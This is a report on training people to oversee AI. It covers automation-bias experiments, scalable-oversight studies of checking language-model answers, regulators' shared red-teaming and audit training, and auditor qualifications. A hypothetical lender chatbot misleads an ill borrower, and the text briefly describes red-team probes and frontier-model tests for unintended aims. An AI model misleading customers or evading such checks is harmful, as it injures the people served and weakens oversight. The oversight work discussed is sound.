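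Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others.

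The students obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they expected it to make mistakes. On average they guessed that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so they thought it was wrong about three times as often as it was. This casts doubt on AI literacy courses that concentrate on telling people that AI makes mistakes.

Skitka then tried several remedies in an experiment that *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) also appears to report. This time 144 students flew the simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, and everyone had the aid. During training, some students learned that they could check its instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, that this leads to errors of omission and commission, and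 how to prevent both.

On average, students told that they could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, those told that they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59. The short explanation therefore cut errors of commission by about a third compared with the usual training, but these students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

Skitka reports that the explanation also did better than the plain order to check, but this is less certain. With about 32 solo pilots or pairs in each group, the averages and standard deviations in her report give a difference of 0.72 errors with a margin of roughly ±0.95, which could easily be chance. The explanation's advantage over the usual training is 1.25 errors, with a margin of ±0.82. Her analysis also leaves out how often trained students ignored correct instructions, so part of the improvement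 may come from being more willing to reject instructions in general, rather than from being better at telling wrong ones from right ones.

None of the remedies, including the explanation and the order to check, detectably reduced errors of omission. The students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average. This is probably because an instruction on the screen also reminds students to check it, whereas nothing prompts them to check when an alarm is missing. To catch these events, they had to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight while steering with the joystick, which is no less tiring for someone who knows about errors of omission.

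In offices that use AI to sort cases, a caseworker who has learned about automation bias may look harder at a claim that the system flagged, but the training gives her no opportunity to check the thousands that it passed. DWP sends staff a random sample of low-scoring requests, which gives them that opportunity without depending on anyone's vigilance.

Working in pairs did not help either. Pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. One member of each pair flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped to watch the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. They could talk to each other, and each could assume that the other was watching. Skitka's result suggests that adding a second busy person to the same screen may not reduce errors. It doesn't test the EU's rule on biometric identification, which requires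 two people to confirm a match separately.

Skitka also wanted to know why people follow wrong instructions when better information is available. They might see the gauges and discount them, or they might never look. In a questionnaire, 70 students imagined flying an airliner whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. They generally trusted the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges. If so, a course should spend less time on how to weigh conflicting evidence and more on building the habit of looking for it. However, people may reason better when answering a questionnaire without time pressure than when they are busy flying.

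### Practising with a system that fails

Trainers can also let people see the machine fail instead of just telling them that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two methods in an experiment with 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

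All the students heard in training that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it then worked perfectly through ten practice faults. For the rest, it stayed silent on two of the ten, and the experimenter told them after each practice session how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The groups were small, but this is a very large effect for an afternoon's practice with two failures.

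The advantage from practice also vanished quickly, because the other students caught up. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practised. One real failure had apparently taught them as much as the practice. But people at work may not get that lesson. An operator whose cabin is losing oxygen will find out that the alarm failed, whereas a caseworker who pays a fraudulent claim may never learn of the mistake. Even if she does, the harm has already happened. Practice with planted failures can teach people the lesson before then.

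The aid misdiagnosed the last fault in the test, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The groups did about equally badly. The practice had taught students that the aid might stay silent, and they monitored the system more closely when all seemed well, but they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as before. With only one wrong diagnosis and 23 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper with the opposite pattern. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded.

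People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable, rather than to distrust the machine in general. Bahner and colleagues point out that this is desirable, since general distrust would keep people from making full use of a good system. But it also makes training harder to design, because a course for benefits caseworkers would have to include wrongly flagged claims, fraudulent claims that got low scores, and any other kind of failure the staff are supposed to catch.

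Among students who ordered the wrong repair, about four in five had not called up all the readings that would have exposed the error. This supports Skitka's view that people mostly fail to look. But the rest had seen everything they needed and followed the advice anyway. Telling them to check would not have helped, because they needed to be better at diagnosing faults or more confident in their own diagnosis.

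The experiments suggest that an explanation can help people resist wrong advice, but that they need practice to catch missed alarms. This conclusion is tentative because the studies were small and tested students straight after the training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this field, says that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but training can still make a difference. It reduced errors of commission in Skitka's study and greatly improved the Berlin students' response to the first missed alarm.

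Medical schools are beginning to combine explanations of AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that began with a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a web exercise that included a chatbot. It notes that there is still little empirical research on automation bias at this stage of medical training.

### Checking answers in an unfamiliar subject

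Skitka's students had gauges that were always right. People who check a language model's answers often have nothing as reliable, and the model may be better at the subject than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this position. It is part of research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

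In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with two possible answers. They could talk to GPT-4, which got 75% of these questions right, and they knew that it was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability of each answer before and after the conversation. Half first had to read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. Considering the alternative was meant to reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already believes.

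Reading both arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 was right more often than wrong, so a smaller loss of accuracy on its right answers could cancel the gain. For example, if it gave three right answers for every wrong one, a 3-point drop in accuracy on the right answers would cancel a 9-point rise on the wrong ones. An organisation that mainly fears missed errors might still teach its staff to ask a chatbot for the best case against its own answer, as long as it accepts that they will also reject more correct answers.

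The second study is more worrying because participants became more confident in GPT-4's long answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This happened whether or not GPT-4 guided their research. "Check the source" is standard advice in AI courses, including the College of Policing's short course on Copilot. It works well when a single fact settles the matter, such as whether West Ham played Maccabi Tel Aviv. But on a complicated question, someone who starts out believing the answer can find enough support online to feel that she has checked it.

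Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier and more optimistic experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both unassisted people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have kept talking because the question was hard, so this doesn't prove that cross-examining a chatbot is harmful. The good results could have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

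Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which also suggests that subject knowledge is important. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when they weren't. A course in tenancy law or radiology might therefore help an overseer more than a course about AI, although none of these experiments compared the two. Subject knowledge isn't enough on its own, though, as the physicians in Pakistan showed.

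### What overseers think their job is

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the cases, questions or faults that participants faced. Real overseers often have to decide for themselves which outputs to check, and experts don't necessarily do this well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each.

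Many of them went through the tests one by one, in effect grading them again, and found this frustrating and ineffective. The reaction is understandable from people who used to grade tests themselves, but it loses whatever time the system saved, and at 15 seconds per answer the second grading is unlikely to be better than the first.

Participants were happier when they used what they knew about the system's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or focused on borderline cases. In a real exam, the latter would mean checking tests just below the pass mark, where one wrong point changes the outcome. Some participants liked to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep people motivated, but they could miss the AI's worst mistakes if those are in tests they don't enjoy grading.

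Training could help overseers use their limited time well by teaching them where the system tends to fail, which errors matter most, and why they should also check some outputs at random to find unexpected failures. The workshop participants asked for a clearer account of their responsibilities, more insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a chance to contribute meaningfully to the work, and contact with other overseers. Employers have to provide most of these, and a course can't make up for a vague job description. The workshops explored what experts experienced and wanted, so they don't show which way of checking catches the most errors.

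Some questions that overseers face have no correct answer that an experimenter could build into a test. For example, a grading system might be accurate on average but give unfairly low marks to students who write in a second language, and someone has to decide how much unfairness justifies switching it off. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) propose training for this kind of judgment. They draw on how early monastic communities made decisions, through private reflection and attentive listening.

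In one of their exercises, participants read about a realistic AI application and write down their thoughts on it. Each person then picks the risk that seems most serious and proposes one remedy. The group sits in a circle, and everyone reads their notes aloud without explanation or comment while the others write down what they hear. Finally, each person chooses someone else's recommendation. The rules stop the most senior or talkative person from dominating and make people take in concerns they might otherwise have argued with.

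Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024, with a company, a group of AI researchers and a group of university students, to test whether the method was workable in different settings. They moderated the sessions themselves. The method seems a reasonable way to prepare the people who set an oversight policy, because it brings out disagreements about what the system should do. Its value is less obvious for someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, because the exercise concerns the risks of a whole application and the pilots were not designed to test whether participants later noticed more errors or intervened more often.

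### Workload, incentives and interfaces

Critics of policies that rely on human oversight, notably Ben Green, argue that workload, incentives and interfaces make oversight fail, whatever training people have had. A caseworker with 15 seconds per case can't use what she learned about checking documents. If her manager counts the cases she closes, every override takes extra time and brings her no credit. If the screen shows only the system's recommendation, she has nothing to compare it with. On this view, a training requirement could do harm, because an agency can point to its trained staff and keep using a system that nobody effectively controls.

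Much of the evidence fits the objection. The review that says training cannot prevent automation bias also finds that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention, and that both experts and novices are susceptible. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, calls the belief that people will review AI output effectively and consistently "an assumption that does not always hold true".

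Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. A hospital could ask physicians to enter a provisional diagnosis before the software shows its own. A course could teach them to do this, but software can enforce it even when they are busy.

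*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested another change to the interface. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. Three other language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

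A change to the screen improved the performance of people who had already taken a course, which supports the critics up to a point. But besides encouraging physicians to think, the traffic light showed them which recommendations three other models had rated as doubtful, so part of the checking moved from the physician to the software. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and a physician who has learned to trust it may do worse than one who never had it.

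Defenders of training can reply that it works when organisations also fix the other problems, and Skitka's experiment gives them some support. Her students could check each instruction at a glance against gauges they knew to be right, and under those conditions a short explanation reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, but this change to the interface had no detectable effect. A warning that appears every time doesn't help people tell which instruction is wrong, and they presumably stop noticing it. Changing the interface is therefore not guaranteed to be a substitute for training.

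The reply is weaker on errors of omission. Skitka's explanation didn't reduce them even though the gauges were in plain view, probably because the students had other tasks. Practice with missed alarms did reduce them in Berlin, where students also had other tasks, but only at the first failure. If an organisation depends on people noticing what its system fails to flag, regularly giving them unflagged cases to review would be safer than relying on a course.

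A trial could test the reply directly by giving physicians or caseworkers either an AI course or a comparison course, and either the ordinary screen or an improved one. Comparing the four groups would show the course's effect with each screen, and whether the improved screen makes the course more effective. The trial with traffic lights covered only two of the four groups, because all of its physicians had taken the AI training. If untrained physicians gained as much from the lights and did as well with them, a hospital would have little reason to pay for 20 hours of teaching. If only trained physicians knew when to doubt a green light, the hospital would need both the course and the lights.

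## Regulators: shared training across agencies

A hospital that uses AI usually has to satisfy several regulators. Each of them needs staff who can tell whether an AI system works, and such people are hard to recruit and keep. Article 70 of the EU's AI Act lists the expertise that authorities must have but leaves them to decide how to get it. Some regulators have begun to learn together by exchanging information with neighbouring agencies, joining international networks or sending staff on shared courses.

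### One chatbot, three sets of rules

Suppose a British lender lets customers ask a chatbot about their loans. A borrower writes that she has been in hospital, has missed a payment and wants to know her options. The chatbot replies that she can't pause her repayments, although the lender's policy allows it. It then offers her a larger loan to clear the arrears and calls it free for three months, without mentioning the arrangement fee. The lender's marketing department later uses the conversation, including the hospital stay, to decide what to advertise to her.

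Financial rules govern how the lender treats a borrower in difficulty and how it checks whether she can afford the new loan. Consumer law prohibits misleading claims about the loan's price, and data protection law restricts what the lender may do with information about her health.

An inspector from the financial regulator would probably spot the bad advice on repayments, but she might never ask where the transcript went. A data protection specialist would follow the transcript, but he could mistake the chatbot's answer for a correct one if he doesn't know that lenders can pause repayments. A consumer lawyer would compare the offer with the loan's terms and find the missing fee. In practice these roles overlap, because Britain's financial regulator also enforces some consumer law.

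All three could still miss a pattern in which the chatbot refuses a repayment pause to people who mention an illness and sells them a loan instead. Someone has to look at the health information, the repayment policy and the sales offers together to see it.

The regulators' remedies could also conflict. The data protection regulator might want the lender to delete conversations after a month, because the lender has no good reason to keep medical details. The financial regulator might want the lender to keep the conversations for years, to trace everyone who got the wrong answer. The lender could perhaps satisfy both by storing the advice without the medical details, but only if the two regulators talk to each other before they write to the lender.

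### The UK's skill-share group

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. The competition regulator also enforces consumer law, so the forum covers every set of rules in the chatbot example. The four regulators use its internal AI Audit Skill Share group to build their ability to audit the AI systems of the firms they regulate. In April, the DRCF (2026) described the group's recent sessions and its plans.

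At a session in November 2025, participants reviewed each regulator's statutory powers to investigate firms and hold them accountable for how they develop or use AI. An auditor who wants to test a lender's chatbot, for example, has to know whether she can demand access or only ask for it. Participants also learned what the regulators had in common, which helped the group decide what to cover next.

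The March 2026 session was about using formal powers to gather information, including for more technically complex audits. Participants discussed how to get more useful answers from firms. The wording of a request can matter a great deal. A regulator that asks a lender whether it tests its chatbot will probably hear that it does. It would learn more by asking for the test questions, the share of wrong answers for each version, and 500 conversations about missed payments, selected by a method the regulator specifies.

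Later in 2026 the group plans to look "at a high level" at how to run live and synthetic tests in different sectors. The DRCF's announcement doesn't define these terms, but presumably a live test examines the system that customers are using, while a synthetic test feeds it invented cases. For the lender's chatbot, regulators could invent two groups of borrowers whose messages differ only in whether they mention an illness. If the chatbot wrongly refused a pause to 10% of the healthy borrowers and 20% of the ill ones, about 200 conversations with each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A short program could run all the conversations in an afternoon without using real customers' data.

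That test wouldn't show what the marketing department does with the transcripts. To find that out, regulators would need access to the lender's own systems, which is more intrusive. The group intends to discuss access to systems and datasets, as well as what is proportionate. It also plans to follow new standards, look at certification for AI systems and the people who audit them, and invite outside experts. Regulators that don't belong to the DRCF can ask to take part.

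The published evidence that the group works consists of endorsements. Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, said it plays a key role in strengthening regulators' audit capabilities. Devon Troup, a technology policy manager at the communications regulator Ofcom, called it "a brilliant opportunity" to bring together technical experts from all four regulators. These endorsements are evidence of reaction, the lowest level in Kirkpatrick's scheme, and come from the organiser and one member. The DRCF also says that pooling experience is "already helping to accelerate learning", but does not give a basis for the claim.

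### An earlier proposal for a shared hub

British regulators had been asking for something like this for years. In 2022, The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* reported on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors. The government's Office for AI commissioned the study, and a working group convened by the data protection regulator advised on it.

Many regulators were only starting to deal with AI, and all faced similar obstacles. They lacked knowledge, skills and money, had trouble attracting and retaining talented people, and did not coordinate enough. The interviewees saw a need for a shared vocabulary and thought shared training would be useful. They also wanted a map of how firms in each regulator's field use AI, what risks this creates and which risks no regulator covers. Existing forums helped, but they met only some of these needs, left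 out some areas of regulation and had no secure funding.

The study recommended a new body, the AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. It would train regulators' staff, build software tools for them, look for gaps between their responsibilities and help them share experts. Joining would be voluntary, and small regulators would have to benefit as much as large ones. The hub would be based at a politically independent institution that was an established centre of excellence in AI. The Turing Institute itself fits that description, so it may have had an interest in the recommendation. The interviews are good evidence of what regulators felt they lacked, but they aren't evidence that a hub would have supplied it.

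The skill-share group does a small part of what the hub would have done. The DRCF's announcement doesn't mention the study, so the two may be separate responses to the same problem. The group belongs to the regulators, and four of them set it up, whereas the hub was meant for regulators of every size and sector. A small regulator in health or education may now ask to join, but it would have to find staff time for a group whose agenda four larger bodies have shaped.

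### UNESCO's programme with the Dutch authority

In *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), one of the bodies that supervise AI in the Netherlands, announced a programme with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO was to write case studies, collect good practices, organise training sessions and report on how authorities in Europe and beyond supervise AI. The EU pays for the project.

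The partners have since produced teaching material. RDI offers ten publications in English, including an *AI Supervision Training Toolkit* and two sets of use cases for training supervisors. One case study concerns an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, and another publication covers how the AI Act applies to a chatbot for public bodies. Cases like these suit classes with officials from different agencies, because a data protection official and an equality official who study the same benefits algorithm will probably ask for different documents, and each can learn why the other wants them.

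The programme also covers two ways of testing AI systems. *Red teaming* means deliberately looking for ways an attacker or an ordinary customer could make a system fail. *Benchmarking* means comparing the scores of several systems, or several versions of one system, on the same set of tasks. UNESCO's podcast series *Hands-On AI Supervision*, which has six episodes and lasts just over three hours, covers both. In UNESCO's *Red Teaming as a Supervisory Tool*, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury discusses methods that authorities can adopt even with limited resources. A podcast is a cheap way to reach inspectors in many countries, but despite the series' title, it gives them no practice in testing systems.

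UNESCO has a separate playbook, *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025), for people who want to run an exercise themselves. Its steps include setting up a coordination group, choosing a format, and defining the challenges and prompts. It distinguishes unintended consequences, such as bias, from deliberate attacks.

Three regulators could follow those steps with the lender's chatbot. The coordination group might include one person from each regulator and someone who knows how the chatbot works. In the first round, participants would look for unintended harm by writing as ordinary customers. One customer might have just left hospital, another might make the same request in poor English, and a third might not realise she is in arrears. In the second round, participants would act as attackers and try, for example, to get the chatbot to reveal another borrower's balance. They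 would save every prompt and answer.

The regulators could then mark the answers separately before discussing them. If the financial inspector marked the refusal of a pause as a serious breach and her colleague from data protection passed it, he would learn about a rule he didn't know. She might learn that the chatbot should never have asked for the name of the hospital. It is hard to reproduce this exchange when each agency trains alone.

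A red-team exercise shows that a failure can happen but not how often it does. The regulators could measure the frequency by turning their most revealing prompts into a benchmark and asking five lenders' chatbots the same 400 questions. They would have to keep the questions secret or change them regularly, since a lender that knew them could correct only those answers.

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* observed that there was no clear consensus on how to conduct red teaming or what skills it requires. Until there is one, a shared course risks spreading one trainer's habits to every agency.

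### A network of supervisors

UNESCO and RDI also try to connect supervisors with one another. In May 2025 they held a one-day meeting in Paris. The programme, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), lists speakers from Brazil's data protection authority, Sweden's telecoms regulator and the EU's data protection supervisor. One session was about how authorities in different sectors can share information and coordinate enforcement.

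UNESCO published the papers from that meeting in November as *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025). In one of them, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute argues that supervisors have to keep interpreting what an AI system does in use, because nobody can completely specify a learning system's behaviour in advance. They therefore can't treat AI like aircraft or nuclear reactors. He proposes seven building blocks for this kind of supervision, including early-warning systems and units that monitor AI continuously. An authority new to this work could begin by appointing an oversight lead and building a library of past cases.

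The library is the most useful of these ideas for training. Zandermann wants it to preserve precedents, failures and corrective actions. If authorities shared their libraries, they could build exercises from inspections that went wrong in other countries. They would need to agree on how to remove confidential information about firms, and be willing to admit failures to their peers.

UNESCO announced a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities at a forum in Bangkok in June 2025, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. Saudi Arabia has since joined, which gives its data and AI authority access to international expertise and a formal channel for cooperation with its counterparts, according to SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*. Because the members' legal systems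 differ so much, they will find it easier to share methods for testing a chatbot than lessons on when to fine the company that runs it.

*Pathways* says two older European networks have shown that shared experience can make institutions ready sooner. This claim comes from the Paris discussion about such networks, so it is the opinion of people who believe in them. The programme has produced publications, held meetings and gained members, but this activity does not show that it works.

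### A mixed course and a toolkit for one sector

The week-long course *AI governance in practice*, held in Sarajevo in June 2026, mixed participants even more thoroughly. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, ran it through its training academy, together with the Regional School of Public Administration (ReSPA) and Bosnia and Herzegovina's communications regulator. Three weeks before the course, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) had published a toolkit for just one kind of regulator, the authorities that supervise stock markets, brokers and investment funds.

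| | Sarajevo course | IOSCO toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Up to 30 policymakers, regulators, company staff and civil society representatives | Securities regulators in IOSCO's 130 member organisations |
| Form | 42.5 hours: five online modules, then five days in person | A report, with a shorter version to use during inspections |
| Subject | AI governance in healthcare, finance, public services and other sectors | AI in capital markets |
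| Assessment | Online pre-training (pass mark 80%); group work and a final project (70%) | None; it is a reference document |

Most of the Sarajevo course consisted of group exercises. ITU's *AI governance in practice* lists role-play about biased algorithms and deepfake scams, a "risk radar" for sorting dangers, and a simulation in which teams represented countries with conflicting rules. On the last day, participants presented a five-year plan for governing AI in their own country or institution. The preparatory online modules lasted 25 to 30 minutes each, so the theory took at most about two and a half hours.

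The assessment reached Kirkpatrick's second level, learning, which is more than the DRCF has reported for its group. But group work and simulations made up 60% of the final mark, and the plan and a closing reflection made up the rest. Someone whose team got full marks for the first part needed only a quarter of the remaining marks to earn a certificate. Rewarding cooperation is reasonable in a course about cooperation, but it makes the marks weak evidence of what any one person can do. The assessment also doesn't test whether a regulator could find a fault in an AI system.

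ReSPA (2026) reported that the exchange among participants had "helped administrations better understand shared challenges". But the article is dated 15 June, the first day of the course, so this must have been a hoped-for result.

IOSCO's toolkit covers a much narrower subject in more detail. It took two years to produce, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), which reproduces the official announcement. The toolkit has three layers, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The first sets out where AI may cause trouble in capital markets. The second provides tools for examining a firm's governance, dependence on outside suppliers, disclosures and record-keeping, with sample questions for inspectors. The third suggests indicators for monitoring how much firms use AI, and ways to collect them.

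An inspector can use the toolkit to decide how much attention a system deserves. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarises the three factors she should weigh: how complex the system is, how closely people oversee it, and how much harm it could do to clients and the market. Oversight has four degrees, from most human involvement to least. For example, a broker's AI could suggest investments to an employee, buy shares only if an employee approves, buy them unless an employee objects, or buy them without involving anyone.

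These categories give inspectors in different countries the same words for the same arrangement. But they describe who is allowed to stop a purchase, not whether that person would notice a bad one, so an employee who approves 300 trades an hour still counts as "in the loop".

A toolkit for one sector can take other regulators' rules into account. According to Mondaq's summary, IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) includes privacy, data protection and discrimination among the harms to clients that supervisors should consider. A securities inspector who uses it may therefore notice that a broker's chatbot collects medical details, even if she has no power to act on what she finds. The toolkit also encourages authorities to share information within and across borders, partly to avoid duplicating work. Its tools are neither binding nor meant to be exhaustive, so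 each authority can decide how much to do.

The survey that accompanied IOSCO's toolkit covered industry practices, not whether inspectors did better work with the toolkit. The toolkit has no published results at any of Kirkpatrick's levels. IOSCO is unusually well placed to get some, because it could compare inspectors who have the toolkit with inspectors who don't. Its members regulate 99% of the world's capital markets, according to one of its officials on the podcast *IA talks AI*, and they are unlikely to all adopt the toolkit at the same time.

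### What regulators gain and lose by sharing

The strongest reason for regulators to share training is that experts are scarce. If only one of four regulators employs someone who knows how to test a language model, the other three can learn from her or compete to hire someone else like her. The problem is worse in poorer countries. The International Monetary Fund has warned that specialised AI expertise is scarce in emerging markets and that financial supervisors may need to draw on outside institutions, according to Ambey in *IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption*. However, a specialist who teaches three other agencies has less time for her own inspections.

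A common vocabulary would prevent some serious misunderstandings between regulators. Data scientists usually use "accuracy" to mean the share of a system's outputs that are right, while data protection lawyers use it to mean that the information a firm holds about a person is correct. A lender could truthfully report that its chatbot is 98% accurate while its records wrongly state that a borrower has defaulted. Two regulators that ask about accuracy may get the same document and draw opposite conclusions. An hour of joint training or a good glossary could clear this up.

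Shared training may also make findings more consistent, so that one regulator doesn't approve a firm's test that another rejects. This is only an advantage if the shared method is good. Regulators with separate methods will sometimes contradict each other, which is a nuisance for firms but can expose a mistake. If they have all learned the same flawed test, they will agree and nobody will notice the flaw.

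Regulators have different legal powers, which limits how much of their shared training they can use. An inspector may learn a technique that requires data her own agency can't compel a firm to provide. A regulator that has lawfully obtained a lender's transcripts may not be free to pass them on. The DRCF group seems to have handled this sensibly by covering each member's powers before methods.

Courses for mixed groups also tend to favour content that everyone can follow. The Sarajevo course had to suit a telecoms regulator, a civil servant and a campaigner, so it could hardly spend two days on how to validate a credit model. Participants may have gone home able to discuss AI governance in general but not to inspect anything. The financial authorities in the Bank for International Settlements' survey train their own staff, so they can set exercises on the models that banks use. Agencies could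 sensibly share training on what is the same everywhere, such as how to design a synthetic test, and each teach its own law and industry separately.

Sharing can also blur responsibility, as it may have done for the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator. After a joint session on the lender's chatbot, the financial regulator might assume that the data protection regulator is handling the transcripts, while the data protection regulator assumes the matter is mainly financial, and the borrower hears from neither. More training wouldn't solve this, because both officials already understand the problem. They need a joint protocol that names a lead regulator for each kind of case, sets a deadline for a reply and requires someone to record the outcome. The DRCF presents its group as a place to build skills, and nothing in its account of the sessions suggests that the group allocates cases.

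The organisers of these programmes have reported what they taught or published, but not whether regulators caught more faults afterwards. Evidence on results has to come from fields such as medicine and child protection, where different professions have trained together for longer. But regulators could run their own trial. They could write a file on a fictional lender's chatbot with twelve faults, four under each set of rules, and some features that look suspicious but are lawful. They would randomly assign staff to a single-agency course, a mixed-agency course of the same length, or the single-agency course plus a one-page protocol setting out who handles what.

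Evaluators would count the faults people found in their own field, the faults in other fields they referred to the right agency, and the lawful features they wrongly reported. A mixed course should increase correct referrals without reducing the number of faults people find in their own field. If the one-page protocol did as well, the agencies could avoid the cost of bringing everyone together.

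## Auditors: qualifications, standards and tests on models with known flaws

Regulators can examine only some of the AI systems in use, so much of the checking falls to auditors, many of whom work for private firms. Britain has more than 500 companies in AI assurance, the wider business of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Clients have little basis for choosing an auditor, because people use "AI audit" for very different jobs and there is no agreement on what an auditor must be able to do.

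### Three jobs called AI audit

Suppose a company sells software that uses a large language model to rank job applicants. One auditor might certify the company's *management system*, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for AI. She reads documents, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own rules, but she may never run the software. For example, she might check that someone assessed the risk of discrimination before the last release. She needs to understand organisations and evidence, and to know enough about AI to notice when a risk assessment has left something out.

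Another auditor might test the ranking software for errors or bias. He needs access to data, knowledge of statistics and some knowledge of hiring, because he has to decide what a good ranking looks like before he can count the bad ones.

The language model underneath may be a *frontier model*, one of the most capable in existence. Examining it for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone attack a computer network or pursuing an aim its developer did not intend, is more like research than accountancy. The examiner has to invent prompts that bring out the behaviour and may need to study the model's internal activity.

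A good result in one of these audits is weak evidence of a good result in the others. The company could have excellent procedures and still sell software that ranks women too low. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (ICAEW, 2025) reports on a panel held by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Cari Miller, an AI governance specialist, said there that performance testing takes a data scientist, whereas governance work might suit an organisational psychologist. Gareth James, of the accountancy firm EY, thought anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used one and helped to build one.

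The jobs may also call for different employers. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could do governance audits and tests that don't require such access, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. The researchers based their recommendation on who does the auditing in other industries and did not measure whether those audits worked.

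### What the international standard requires

Management system audits have the most developed rules. A company can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A *certification body* carries out the audit and issues the certificate, and a national *accreditation body* checks that the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the requirements for certification bodies. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of them in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

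Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems of some kind, within the last five years and under a more experienced auditor.

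The standard requires everyone on the team to be able to apply knowledge of AI and of auditing principles, but expertise in algorithms, data quality and bias can be divided among the members. The team as a whole must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed, which is demanding and probably the most valuable skill on the list.

A team leader must have worked on audits under someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Such people were presumably scarce in 2025, when the standard was less than two years old, so for a transition period of up to two years, experience of information security audits, which cover things like passwords, backups and access rights, can count instead. This is a practical way to start a profession, but it means that someone who has never audited an AI system could lead an AI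 audit.

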